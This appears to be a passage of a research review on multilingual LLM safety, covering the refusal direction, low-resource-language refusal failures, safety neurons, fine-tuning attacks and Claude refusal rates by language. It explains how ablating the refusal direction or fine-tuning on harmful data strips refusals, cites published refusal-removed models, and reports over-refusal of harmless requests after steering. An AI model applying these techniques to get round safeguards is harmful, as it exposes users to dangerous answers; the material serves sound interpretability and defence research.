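Even before the edit, about two of Llama's ten most likely tokens were in the user's language. Together they had 24.5% of the probability on average, less than the English tokens had. Qwen3-8B's top-three figure suggests the same pattern.

A training method gives further support. *TLPO* adjusts a model only at confusion points, using its 16 most likely tokens there. For each candidate $t_i$, the model writes three more tokens so that a program can check whether the text has gone into the wrong language, and this determines a reward $R_i$. The training signal is

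$$A_i = \frac{\pi(t_i)\,(R_i - \mu)}{Z},$$

where $\pi(t_i)$ is the token's current probability, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability, and $Z$ scales the signals so that their sizes add up to 1. Suppose there are only three candidates: a wrong-language token with a probability of 0.5, and two right-language tokens with 0.3 and 0.1. If right tokens earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the signals are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Training pushes the wrong token down and the other two up, and the token that was three times as likely gets three times the push.

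Across four models and four languages (Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese), TLPO raised the share of replies with no wrong-language words from 96.68% to 99.19%. Average accuracy on general tests hardly changed, from 58.35% to 58.08%. Ordinary instruction tuning raised the share to 99.14% but lowered accuracy to 50.71%. TLPO gives the model no new sentences to imitate, so its success suggests that the model could already produce suitable words.

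Those scores do not count English words as errors. When the researchers trained and tested the models under a rule that counted them, the share of clean replies rose only from 63.27% to 77.59%, and accuracy fell by about two points. English words are harder to eliminate, perhaps because many of them are technical terms that are reasonable to use.

None of this explains how the wrong tokens became so probable. Experiments on Command R showed that English-only tuning is one cause, and long token vectors may be another. Marchisio and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. Models may have seen some non-English tokens too rarely to score them properly. Preference tuning may also lower the probability of common words and so raise that of rare or foreign ones, which would explain why this tuning added stray words.

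The evidence also comes mostly from languages with a fair amount of training text, such as Chinese, Arabic and Korean. In a language the model has barely seen, the top of the list may contain no tokens in that language, or only poor ones. Promoting poor tokens would produce a reply in the user's language, but the reply might not be useful.

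## Whether one internal direction controls refusal in every language

In English, a model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. If the same direction controls refusal in other languages, English safety training has built a mechanism that can work in all of them. Experiments suggest that it does control refusal across languages, but harmful requests often fail to trigger it in languages where the model seldom refuses.

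### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the residual stream, a model's running vector of activations, for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Let $H$ be a set of harmful requests, $S$ a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ the vector at a chosen layer once the model has read request $x$. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

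$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x).$$

This method is called difference-in-means. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (4, 0), and the second number cancels out because its average is the same in both sets. If both sets are in Thai, whatever marks a text as Thai should cancel out too, so researchers can compare a Thai direction with an English one.

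Researchers test whether the direction causes refusal by changing the activations while the model is running, since a difference between averages does not show causation. They can delete the part of each activation that lies along $r$. If the model then stops refusing, the direction was necessary for refusal. They can also shift the activations along $r$. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal.

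Arditi and colleagues found both effects in every model they tested. After they added the direction to Gemma 7B, for example, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

### PolyRefuse

Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated these tests in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). They used Google Translate to translate the earlier study's English requests into 13 other languages. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts per language. The team translated the models' replies back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to judge whether each one was a refusal.

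The table shows compliance rates, in per cent, for six of the languages before any intervention.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

These rates include harmless and useless answers, which may partly explain why Llama's Yoruba rate is so far above the 9.3% of unsafe replies that Gaikwad found.

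Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if a model refuses reliably in it. They highlight compliance rates above 10% but do not treat 10% as a strict limit. Qwen's rate is above 10% in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, which they still count as aligned. In practice, they treat only Yoruba as misaligned.

The researchers then computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while the models answered prompts in every language. Compliance rose substantially in all 14 languages and in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi model they tested. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of the requests, removing the English direction raised that to 87%.

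English might be a special case because most of the models' safety training was in English, so the team also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Removing any one of these raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the other aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. A direction from Yoruba transferred poorly, though somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

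Wang and colleagues tested whether removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing only because it damages the model in general. They removed different vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and measured its refusal rate in English and its scores on general tests. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing one comparison vector had no effect on refusal. Removing another lowered the refusal rate to 55% but also cut the score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8. General damage can therefore reduce refusal, but it does not explain the effect of removing the refusal direction.

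Results from other methods also suggest a shared mechanism. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified a small set of neurons involved in safety in several languages, and suppressing them made models less safe in many languages at once. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a refusal direction transfers between English and Chinese in LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

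Some people have permanently removed the refusal direction from open models and published the modified versions. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested two such versions of Llama in 12 European languages. On average, the 8B version gave harmful answers to 59.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.3% for Meta's own model, and the 70B version did so for 67.9%, compared with 3.0%. The share was higher in every language, but by very different amounts. For the 8B version, it was 74.7% in English and 26.2% in German. The paper does not state which language the removed direction came from, and the published versions may differ from Meta's in other ways too.

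### Parallel directions and weaker separation

Wang and colleagues explain how a model could use a shared refusal mechanism across languages and still refuse much less often in some of them. The refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, with high cosine similarity at the layer where the researchers extracted them. But the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are further apart in English than in other languages. A harmful prompt in Thai may therefore lie too close to the harmless ones to trigger refusal.

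In line with this explanation, the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones they refused. The team computed the difference between the answered and refused groups in six languages and used it to move answered prompts back towards the refused group. The models then refused at least 75% of them.

To measure separation, the team used the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is $a$ to others in its own group and $b$ to those in the other group, the score is

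$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, the score is 0.5. An average near 0 means the groups overlap heavily. For Llama, the average was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai.

However, the score poorly predicts how often a model refuses. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. Alternatively, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to refusal. The silhouette score counts distance in any direction, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so they probably differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness. Poor separation along the refusal direction could still explain the failures, but the silhouette score does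 not isolate that direction.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the results for Yoruba might not hold for other low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In the Joshi scheme, Belarusian is in class 3, along with Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, one class below Yoruba.

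Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova describes Belarusian as partially aligned and the last three languages as strongly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found a similar rate to the Belarusian one, 21.0%, for the smaller Qwen model in Thai, but counted Thai as aligned.

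A high compliance rate after an intervention is evidence that the intervention weakened refusal only if the rate was lower before. Compliance in Tajik was 92.0% both before and after removing the direction computed from Tajik prompts, so the removal had no effect on the rate.

Ivanova therefore calculates a normalised effect,

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}},$$

which is the share of the possible increase in compliance that actually occurred. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 99.8%, so

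$$\Delta = \frac{0.998 - 0.247}{1 - 0.247} = \frac{0.751}{0.753} \approx 1.00.$$

Removing the same direction raised compliance in Tajik by only 7.1 points, from 92.0% to 99.1%. The most it could have risen was 8.0 points, so the normalised effect is 0.89. When compliance starts this high, a large effect can look small in the raw rates, and compliance after removal would be high even if removal had no effect.

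The table shows compliance after each direction was removed, in per cent, with the normalised effect in brackets.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
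| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.26) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

The normalised effect exaggerates small changes when compliance starts high. In Tajik, the model refused only about 46 of the 572 requests before the intervention, so a change in ten replies shifts the effect by about 0.22. In English, the same change shifts it by about 0.02. The negative values for Bashkir and Tajik mean the model refused somewhat more often after the intervention, but at −0.91, compliance fell by only 7.4 points.

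Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. The results support this conclusion better for the Bashkir direction than for the Tajik one. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, which is far too much to be sampling error. However, Ivanova did not remove unrelated vectors for comparison, so general damage to the model may account for part of the increase.

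A Bashkir or Tajik direction may fail because it is a poor measurement, so its failure does not show that the language has its own refusal mechanism. Before computing the averages, Wang and colleagues, whose procedure Ivanova followed, dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. In a language where the model almost never refuses, few suitable prompts may remain. The layer matters too. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it. The two were most similar at around layers 35 to 40, so a direction from those layers might transfer better.

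Removing the English refusal direction provides better evidence of a shared mechanism. Doing so eliminated most of the few refusals Qwen still gave in Bashkir and Tajik, so those refusals seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English.

### Adding the English direction

If the refusal mechanism is shared across languages but seldom triggered, adding the English direction should make a model refuse more often. Wang and colleagues found that adding it brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, however, Gemma's compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

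Ivanova found the same pattern in Qwen. Adding the English direction lowered compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, it only roughly halved compliance, to 41% and 43%. The reduction in Yoruba was also about half.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that researchers must add more of the direction in lower-resource languages than in high-resource ones before refusal peaks. Adding more might therefore have reduced compliance further in Bashkir and Tajik, though perhaps the model would also have refused harmless requests.

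Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, observed this side effect when adding the English direction in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, four languages spoken in Nigeria. On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful requests refused rose by about 80 percentage points, but the model then refused at least 98% of harmless requests as well. On Llama 3.1 70B, the share of harmful requests refused rose by 96 to 100 points, but Faruna did not measure refusal of harmless ones.

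Faruna also read 128 replies. The 70B model's refusals mostly identified the harm, while the smaller models' replies mostly expressed uncertainty about the language. Adding the direction to the smaller models may therefore have produced replies that looked like refusals but involved no recognition of harm.

Faruna's figures need caution because some are impossible as reported. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the refusal rate in Igbo starts at 30% and rises by 80 points, which would bring it to 110%. Faruna also finds that adding the English direction made models refuse less often in Arabic, whereas Wang and colleagues found more refusals in every language they tested. Since the Llama 3 8B figures for Arabic also add up to more than 100%, Faruna's result is weak evidence that Arabic is an exception.

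### What a low similarity between directions means

Oppong and colleagues looked only at the geometry and inferred, more pessimistically, that English safety training transfers very little to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed harmful-minus-harmless directions for these languages in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using machine translations that native speakers had corrected. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language they report in detail, the cosine similarity with the English direction was between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

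They did not add or remove any directions, so their results leave open whether the English direction can affect refusal in these languages. Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that it might. The Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one at layer 30, yet removing the English direction eliminated most refusals in Bashkir, and adding it halved compliance. The low similarity means that, at that layer, the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts does not lie along the English refusal direction, but the model can still refuse in Bashkir when something else moves its activations that way.

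The word "universal" describes a direction taken from English better than one taken from another language. A direction from English affected refusal in every language that Wang and colleagues or Ivanova tested, although adding it only partly restored refusal in the strongly misaligned languages. Directions from other languages worked reliably only if the model already refused most harmful requests in the source language, as it did in German, Thai and Belarusian.

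The results cover only three low-resource languages in one model and may differ in other models. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi and had least confidence in the Bashkir, so mistranslated requests may account for some of the compliance. These experiments also require access to a model's activations, so the multilingual evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones. It does not show whether the largest commercial assistants work the same way.

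### One direction or several

Even in English, a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's ability. However, adding any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five dimensions did not fully capture refusal in contexts unrelated to safety.

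One direction seems to matter most for refusing harmful requests in other languages. *Minionese* fitted five directions to refusal in each of three models and measured how well each one separated harmful from harmless prompts in 18 languages. Only the main direction worked well across languages, while the others separated non-English prompts poorly or even in reverse. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the main direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. Even this direction hardly separated the prompts in the lowest-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. Researchers could still detect harmfulness by other means in some languages where the model failed to refuse.

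Changing refusal can also change the language of the reply. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With prompts in eight languages, they looked for features linked to safety and to the prompt's language in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The two kinds of feature pointed in similar directions in the later layers of Llama and Qwen but were mostly separate in Gemma.

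When the researchers altered safety features, the models sometimes wrote fewer lines in the expected language, and in one case the output switched to another language entirely. The similarity between safety features and language features helped predict how much the change would disrupt the reply language. A developer who strengthens refusal by editing activations should therefore check that the model still replies in the user's language, especially if its safety and language features overlap as they do in Llama and Qwen.

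## Whether models recognise harm in languages where they do not refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised the harm without this triggering a refusal. "Recognise" here means only that the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. The replies look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the model cannot tell the requests apart, it needs to learn more Amharic, or more about harm in Amharic. If it can, it may need only a small adjustment.

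Measurements inside open models suggest that recognition often survives where refusal fails. For the languages with the least training text, the evidence conflicts.

### Scores and thresholds

Aziz, Hanif and Koto test recognition by giving each prompt a harmfulness score in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The score is

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v,$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation vector at a middle layer once it has read prompt $x$, and $v$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, which the researchers call a harmfulness direction. They compute it from prompts in ten high-resource languages, so $v$ contains no information from the low-resource languages on which they test it.

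They use the AUC to measure how well the score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas refusal may depend on how high they are. In this invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores 6 or more.

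| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Language A | 3, 4, 5, 7 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 1 of 4 |
| Language B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |

In language A, every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, but most of the harmful prompts fall below the refusal threshold. Adding 3 to each score would make the model refuse all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Such a shift would not help in language B, because the score there is unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful.

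### Refusal and recognition in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, the translated set of harmful and harmless prompts, to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped languages by the same Common Crawl thresholds as Deng's team. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group, so they still distinguished somewhat between harmful and harmless prompts in those languages.

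In low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its replies were no evidence that it could tell them apart.

The harmfulness score did separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including some where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average in all three models, as in language A.

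The direction also affects refusal. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored refusal in many cases in low-resource languages.

The paper's title makes a sharper distinction than these results support. The same score serves as both the measure of recognition and the signal that triggers refusal, so a low score could also be described as weak recognition. The results better support the paper's more cautious conclusion that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

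The high AUC may also overstate how well the models recognise harm. PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so the score may partly reflect differences in topic and style.

### A repair using 32 examples

If the signal is present but too low, a developer might correct it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues tried this in the six low-resource languages:

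1. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and used these directions to reduce each prompt's activations to ten numbers.
2. They trained a simple classifier on those numbers, using high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and set its threshold on the same data.
3. When the classifier labelled a new prompt harmful, they added the pooled direction $v$ to the model's activations at one layer. Otherwise they removed it.

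The amount to add is the gap between the upper quartile of scores for harmful prompts and the lower quartile for harmless ones, both taken from high-resource languages. Adding it moves a low-scoring harmful prompt towards the range where the model usually refuses.

They judged the result by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The table shows average selectivity in percentage points.

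| Model | Unmodified | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Two earlier steering methods, adapted to use the same data, did much worse. CAST, which intervenes only when a prompt looks harmful, scored 33.6, no better than the models without steering. AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of its intervention to each prompt, scored 6.8 because it made the models refuse over half of the harmless prompts.

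For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples in the target language, which suggests that the classifier trained on high-resource languages already worked fairly well on their activations in low-resource languages. Llama became less selective until the researchers added target-language examples, so its signal seems to need separate calibration.

The remaining failures also differed between models. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had labelled 93.7% harmless. But in 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly labelled the prompt harmful, and Qwen did not refuse even after the researchers added the direction.

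Amharic is the clearest case of a model seeming to recognise harm but failing to refuse. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts correctly, yet Qwen still did not refuse 52.1% of all harmful prompts even after the direction was added. However, a classifier can use information that the model never uses, so its accuracy is an upper bound on how often the model recognises harm in practice.

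The repair also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts written or edited by native speakers in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Refusal rates rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. The benefit therefore extends beyond unedited machine translations. This comparison used only harmful prompts, so it does not measure how much over-refusal the repair causes in these languages.

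### Weaker clusters outside English

In other measurements, recognition of harm looks much weaker outside English. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared models before and after alignment, using 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences in each of English, German, Hindi and Chinese. They reduced the final layer's activations to the few directions in which they varied most, then measured how far apart the activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences were.

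In Llama 2 7B, the difference between the groups accounted for 0.81% of the variation in English before alignment and 61.20% afterwards. This share rose by only 26.85 percentage points in German, 19.98 in Hindi and 10.09 in Chinese. Most of the other models also gained more in English than in the other languages, and some separated the groups less well in Hindi after alignment than before.

A harder test paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions that often differed by only one or two tokens. English pairs remained distinguishable in the aligned Llama 2, but Hindi pairs did not separate clearly before or after alignment. Verma and Bharadwaj conclude that models need tuning in each language.

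Their results do not directly contradict those of Aziz's team. None of the four languages is low-resource, and recognising a toxic sentence differs from recognising a dangerous request, which may be polite. The measurements also come from different layers. Even with the same prompts and layer, the AUC could be high while the clusters were poorly separated.

To see how, suppose each activation vector has 100 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the first number, which averages 4 points higher for harmful ones. Ranking prompts by that number gives an AUC of about 0.998. But the distance between two prompts depends on all 100 numbers. It averages about 14.1 within a group and 14.7 between groups, so the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are, is only

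$$\frac{14.7 - 14.1}{14.7} \approx 0.04.$$

The harmful and harmless groups overlap almost completely as clusters, but they can nearly always be separated by one number. Looking only at the directions of greatest variation can also miss this difference, because topic or style may vary more than harmfulness. Both sets of results would make sense if English-heavy alignment made harm a prominent feature of English activations but left it a minor, still detectable feature in other languages.

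### Where recognition itself seems to fail

*Minionese*, by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, offers a stricter test because its harmful and harmless prompts are closely matched. The team replaced the harmful phrase in each of 385 harmful requests with a benign one, and human reviewers checked that the length and sentence structure stayed the same. The prompts in each pair therefore differ in little besides the meaning of that phrase. The team translated the pairs into 17 other languages, sorted all 18 languages into four resource tiers, and trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

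In the top three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. The third tier includes Swahili, in which Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests and Aya 95%. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, meaning the model represents the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal.

Results differed in the lowest tier, where the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to 0.5 in the later layers of all three models. Llama refused none of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3% in Zulu. In Guaraní, the silhouette score was near zero or negative at every layer. A low silhouette score alone does not show that recognition failed, but an AUC near 0.5 is stronger evidence that it did, because the classifier could use any direction in the activations.

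The Yoruba result conflicts with the finding by Aziz's team that recognition was well above chance in every language. The matched prompts may explain this, since they remove differences in topic and style that could have raised the AUC in the study by Aziz's team. The choice of layers may also matter, because that study measured recognition in the middle of the network.

Translation errors are another possible explanation. Both teams used Google Translate, but mistranslating a phrase matters more when it is the only difference between two prompts. If the Yoruba version loses that phrase, no classifier can tell the two prompts apart. Running both methods on the same matched prompts, with translations checked by Yoruba speakers, would help settle the question.

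Ifebi and colleagues also sorted failures by language and layer into failures of recognition, failures of action and mixtures of the two. Most were mixtures, with both signals weaker than in English. A few in the lowest tier were failures of recognition, and none was purely a failure of action. This suggests that recognition and action weaken together in languages with fewer resources, but the evidence about the cause is correlational because the study did not intervene in the models.

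The team extends this account to prompts that mix languages or use another script. It attributes many failures on prompts in another script to the model not recognising harm, and those on mixed-language prompts to a disruption in how the model identifies the language. But the classifier and cluster measurements come from ordinary translations, so these explanations remain largely untested.

### Neurons and pathways shared with English

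If a model recognises harm in Bengali but does not refuse, strengthening the parts of the network that handle refusal in English might help. Two related studies from 2026 looked for parts that English shares with other languages.

*Who Transfers Safety?* ranked neurons in the attention layers, separately for each language, by how much switching each one off changed the model's output. The researchers took the top 3% in each layer for harmful prompts and dropped any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. Shared safety neurons are those that remained for both English and the other language.

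In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced links, called pathways, between safety neurons in neighbouring feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They kept a link if both neurons tended to become active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one neuron's activation noticeably changed the other's.

Both teams then masked the shared parts to see whether harmful requests succeeded more often. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on AdvBench prompts translated into languages other than English.

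| Parts masked | Model | No masking | Random parts | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Qwen3 8B | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| Pathways | Qwen3 8B | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| Pathways | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |

Masking shared parts weakened safety more than masking random ones, so the shared parts contribute to safety in several languages. But *Who Transfers Safety?* overstates how much depends on the neurons shared with English when it describes masking them as comparable in effect to masking all of a language's safety neurons. Across two tests, masking the shared neurons raised attack success by about 6 to 12 percentage points, while masking the full sets raised it by 26 to 37. The averages for the full sets include English, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

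In Qwen, masking all the safety pathways raised attack success to 82.7%, but masking only the shared pathways, which are a subset of these, raised it to 91.7%. The effects of individual pathways evidently do not just add up, and masking may disrupt more than refusal.

Both teams next trained only the neurons or pathways important for safety in English, which make up less than 1% of each model's parameters. They used harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation. As a control, they trained an equal number of random neurons or pathways on the same data. The figures below are average attack success rates on MultiJail, in per cent.

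| Parts trained | Model | Before | Random parts | English safety parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Qwen3 8B | 19.9 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| Pathways | Qwen3 8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| Pathways | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Which parts were trained mattered a great deal in Qwen. In Llama, training random parts produced most of the improvement, so the training data accounted for much of it. Miao and colleagues also checked for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusals of these requests rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen but fell slightly in Llama and Gemma.

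The best evidence about whether models recognise harm in a language comes from leaving that language out of the training. When the neuron team trained Llama without Bengali examples, its attack success rate in Bengali still fell from around 70% to around 14% on both tests. Miao and colleagues left out each of five languages in turn when training Gemma, and the average attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. To benefit from refusals taught in other languages, a model must already represent Bengali requests in a way that overlaps with how it represents requests in those languages.

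English examples alone were unreliable in the neuron study, lowering Llama's average rate on MultiJail from 31.5% to 11.0% but raising Gemma's from 10.9% to 23.5%. Examples in several languages may be needed to connect existing representations of harm to refusal. The two studies share two authors, Fei Shen and Tat-Seng Chua, and use similar methods, so they do not confirm each other fully independently.

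### Why damage spreads more easily than protection

Researchers can also learn what a model's languages share by damaging its safety. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) further trained models on harmful examples in a single language. After training on English examples, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2 7B rose from 0% to 50.8% in English, from 0% to 48.6% in Chinese, from 3.4% to 42.5% in Arabic and from 9.0% to 40.0% in Bengali. The model largely kept its ability to answer general knowledge questions in several languages.

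To find out why, the team identified the 20% of weights whose changes mattered most for harmful replies in each language. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 20%. In the version of Qwen2 trained on English examples, the English set overlapped by 90.5% with the Italian set and by 67.7% with the Bengali set, but by only 36.2% with the set that mattered most for ordinary English instructions. Changing only the weights common to all five languages tested raised the share of harmful replies to between 20.0% and 31.7%, depending on the language.

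Weights other than these can also affect refusal. When Poppi and colleagues kept these weights fixed, the same kind of training did similar damage through others. The neurons and pathways found in the later studies may likewise be one of several mechanisms that produce refusal.

A shared mechanism would help to explain why damage spreads easily across languages even though English safety training often transfers poorly to low-resource ones, as Shen's team found. If refusals in English, Arabic and Bengali all depend on the same weights, damaging those weights removes refusal in all three. Strengthening the weights does much less to make the model refuse a harmful request in Amharic if the request produces too weak a signal to trigger refusal.

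## How deployed assistants behave in different languages

Measurements of models' internals come mostly from small open models. The evidence on the commercial assistants that most people use comes from developers' reports, samples of real conversations and tests of the assistants' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a good deal of this evidence. Its recent models refuse harmful requests about equally often in a few widely spoken languages, but their political answers and manner have varied more from language to language.

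### Refusals in seven languages

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, reporting how it tested the model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, breaks refusals down by language. Anthropic wrote harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects, and ran them all in English and six other languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which each of two models gave a harmful reply, and the percentage of harmless requests each refused.

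| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful replies | Opus 4.6, over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5, harmful replies | Sonnet 4.5, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.37 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 0.07 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.66 | 0.14 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.09 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 1.06 | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.82 | 2.91 | 0.08 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1.96 | 0.06 |

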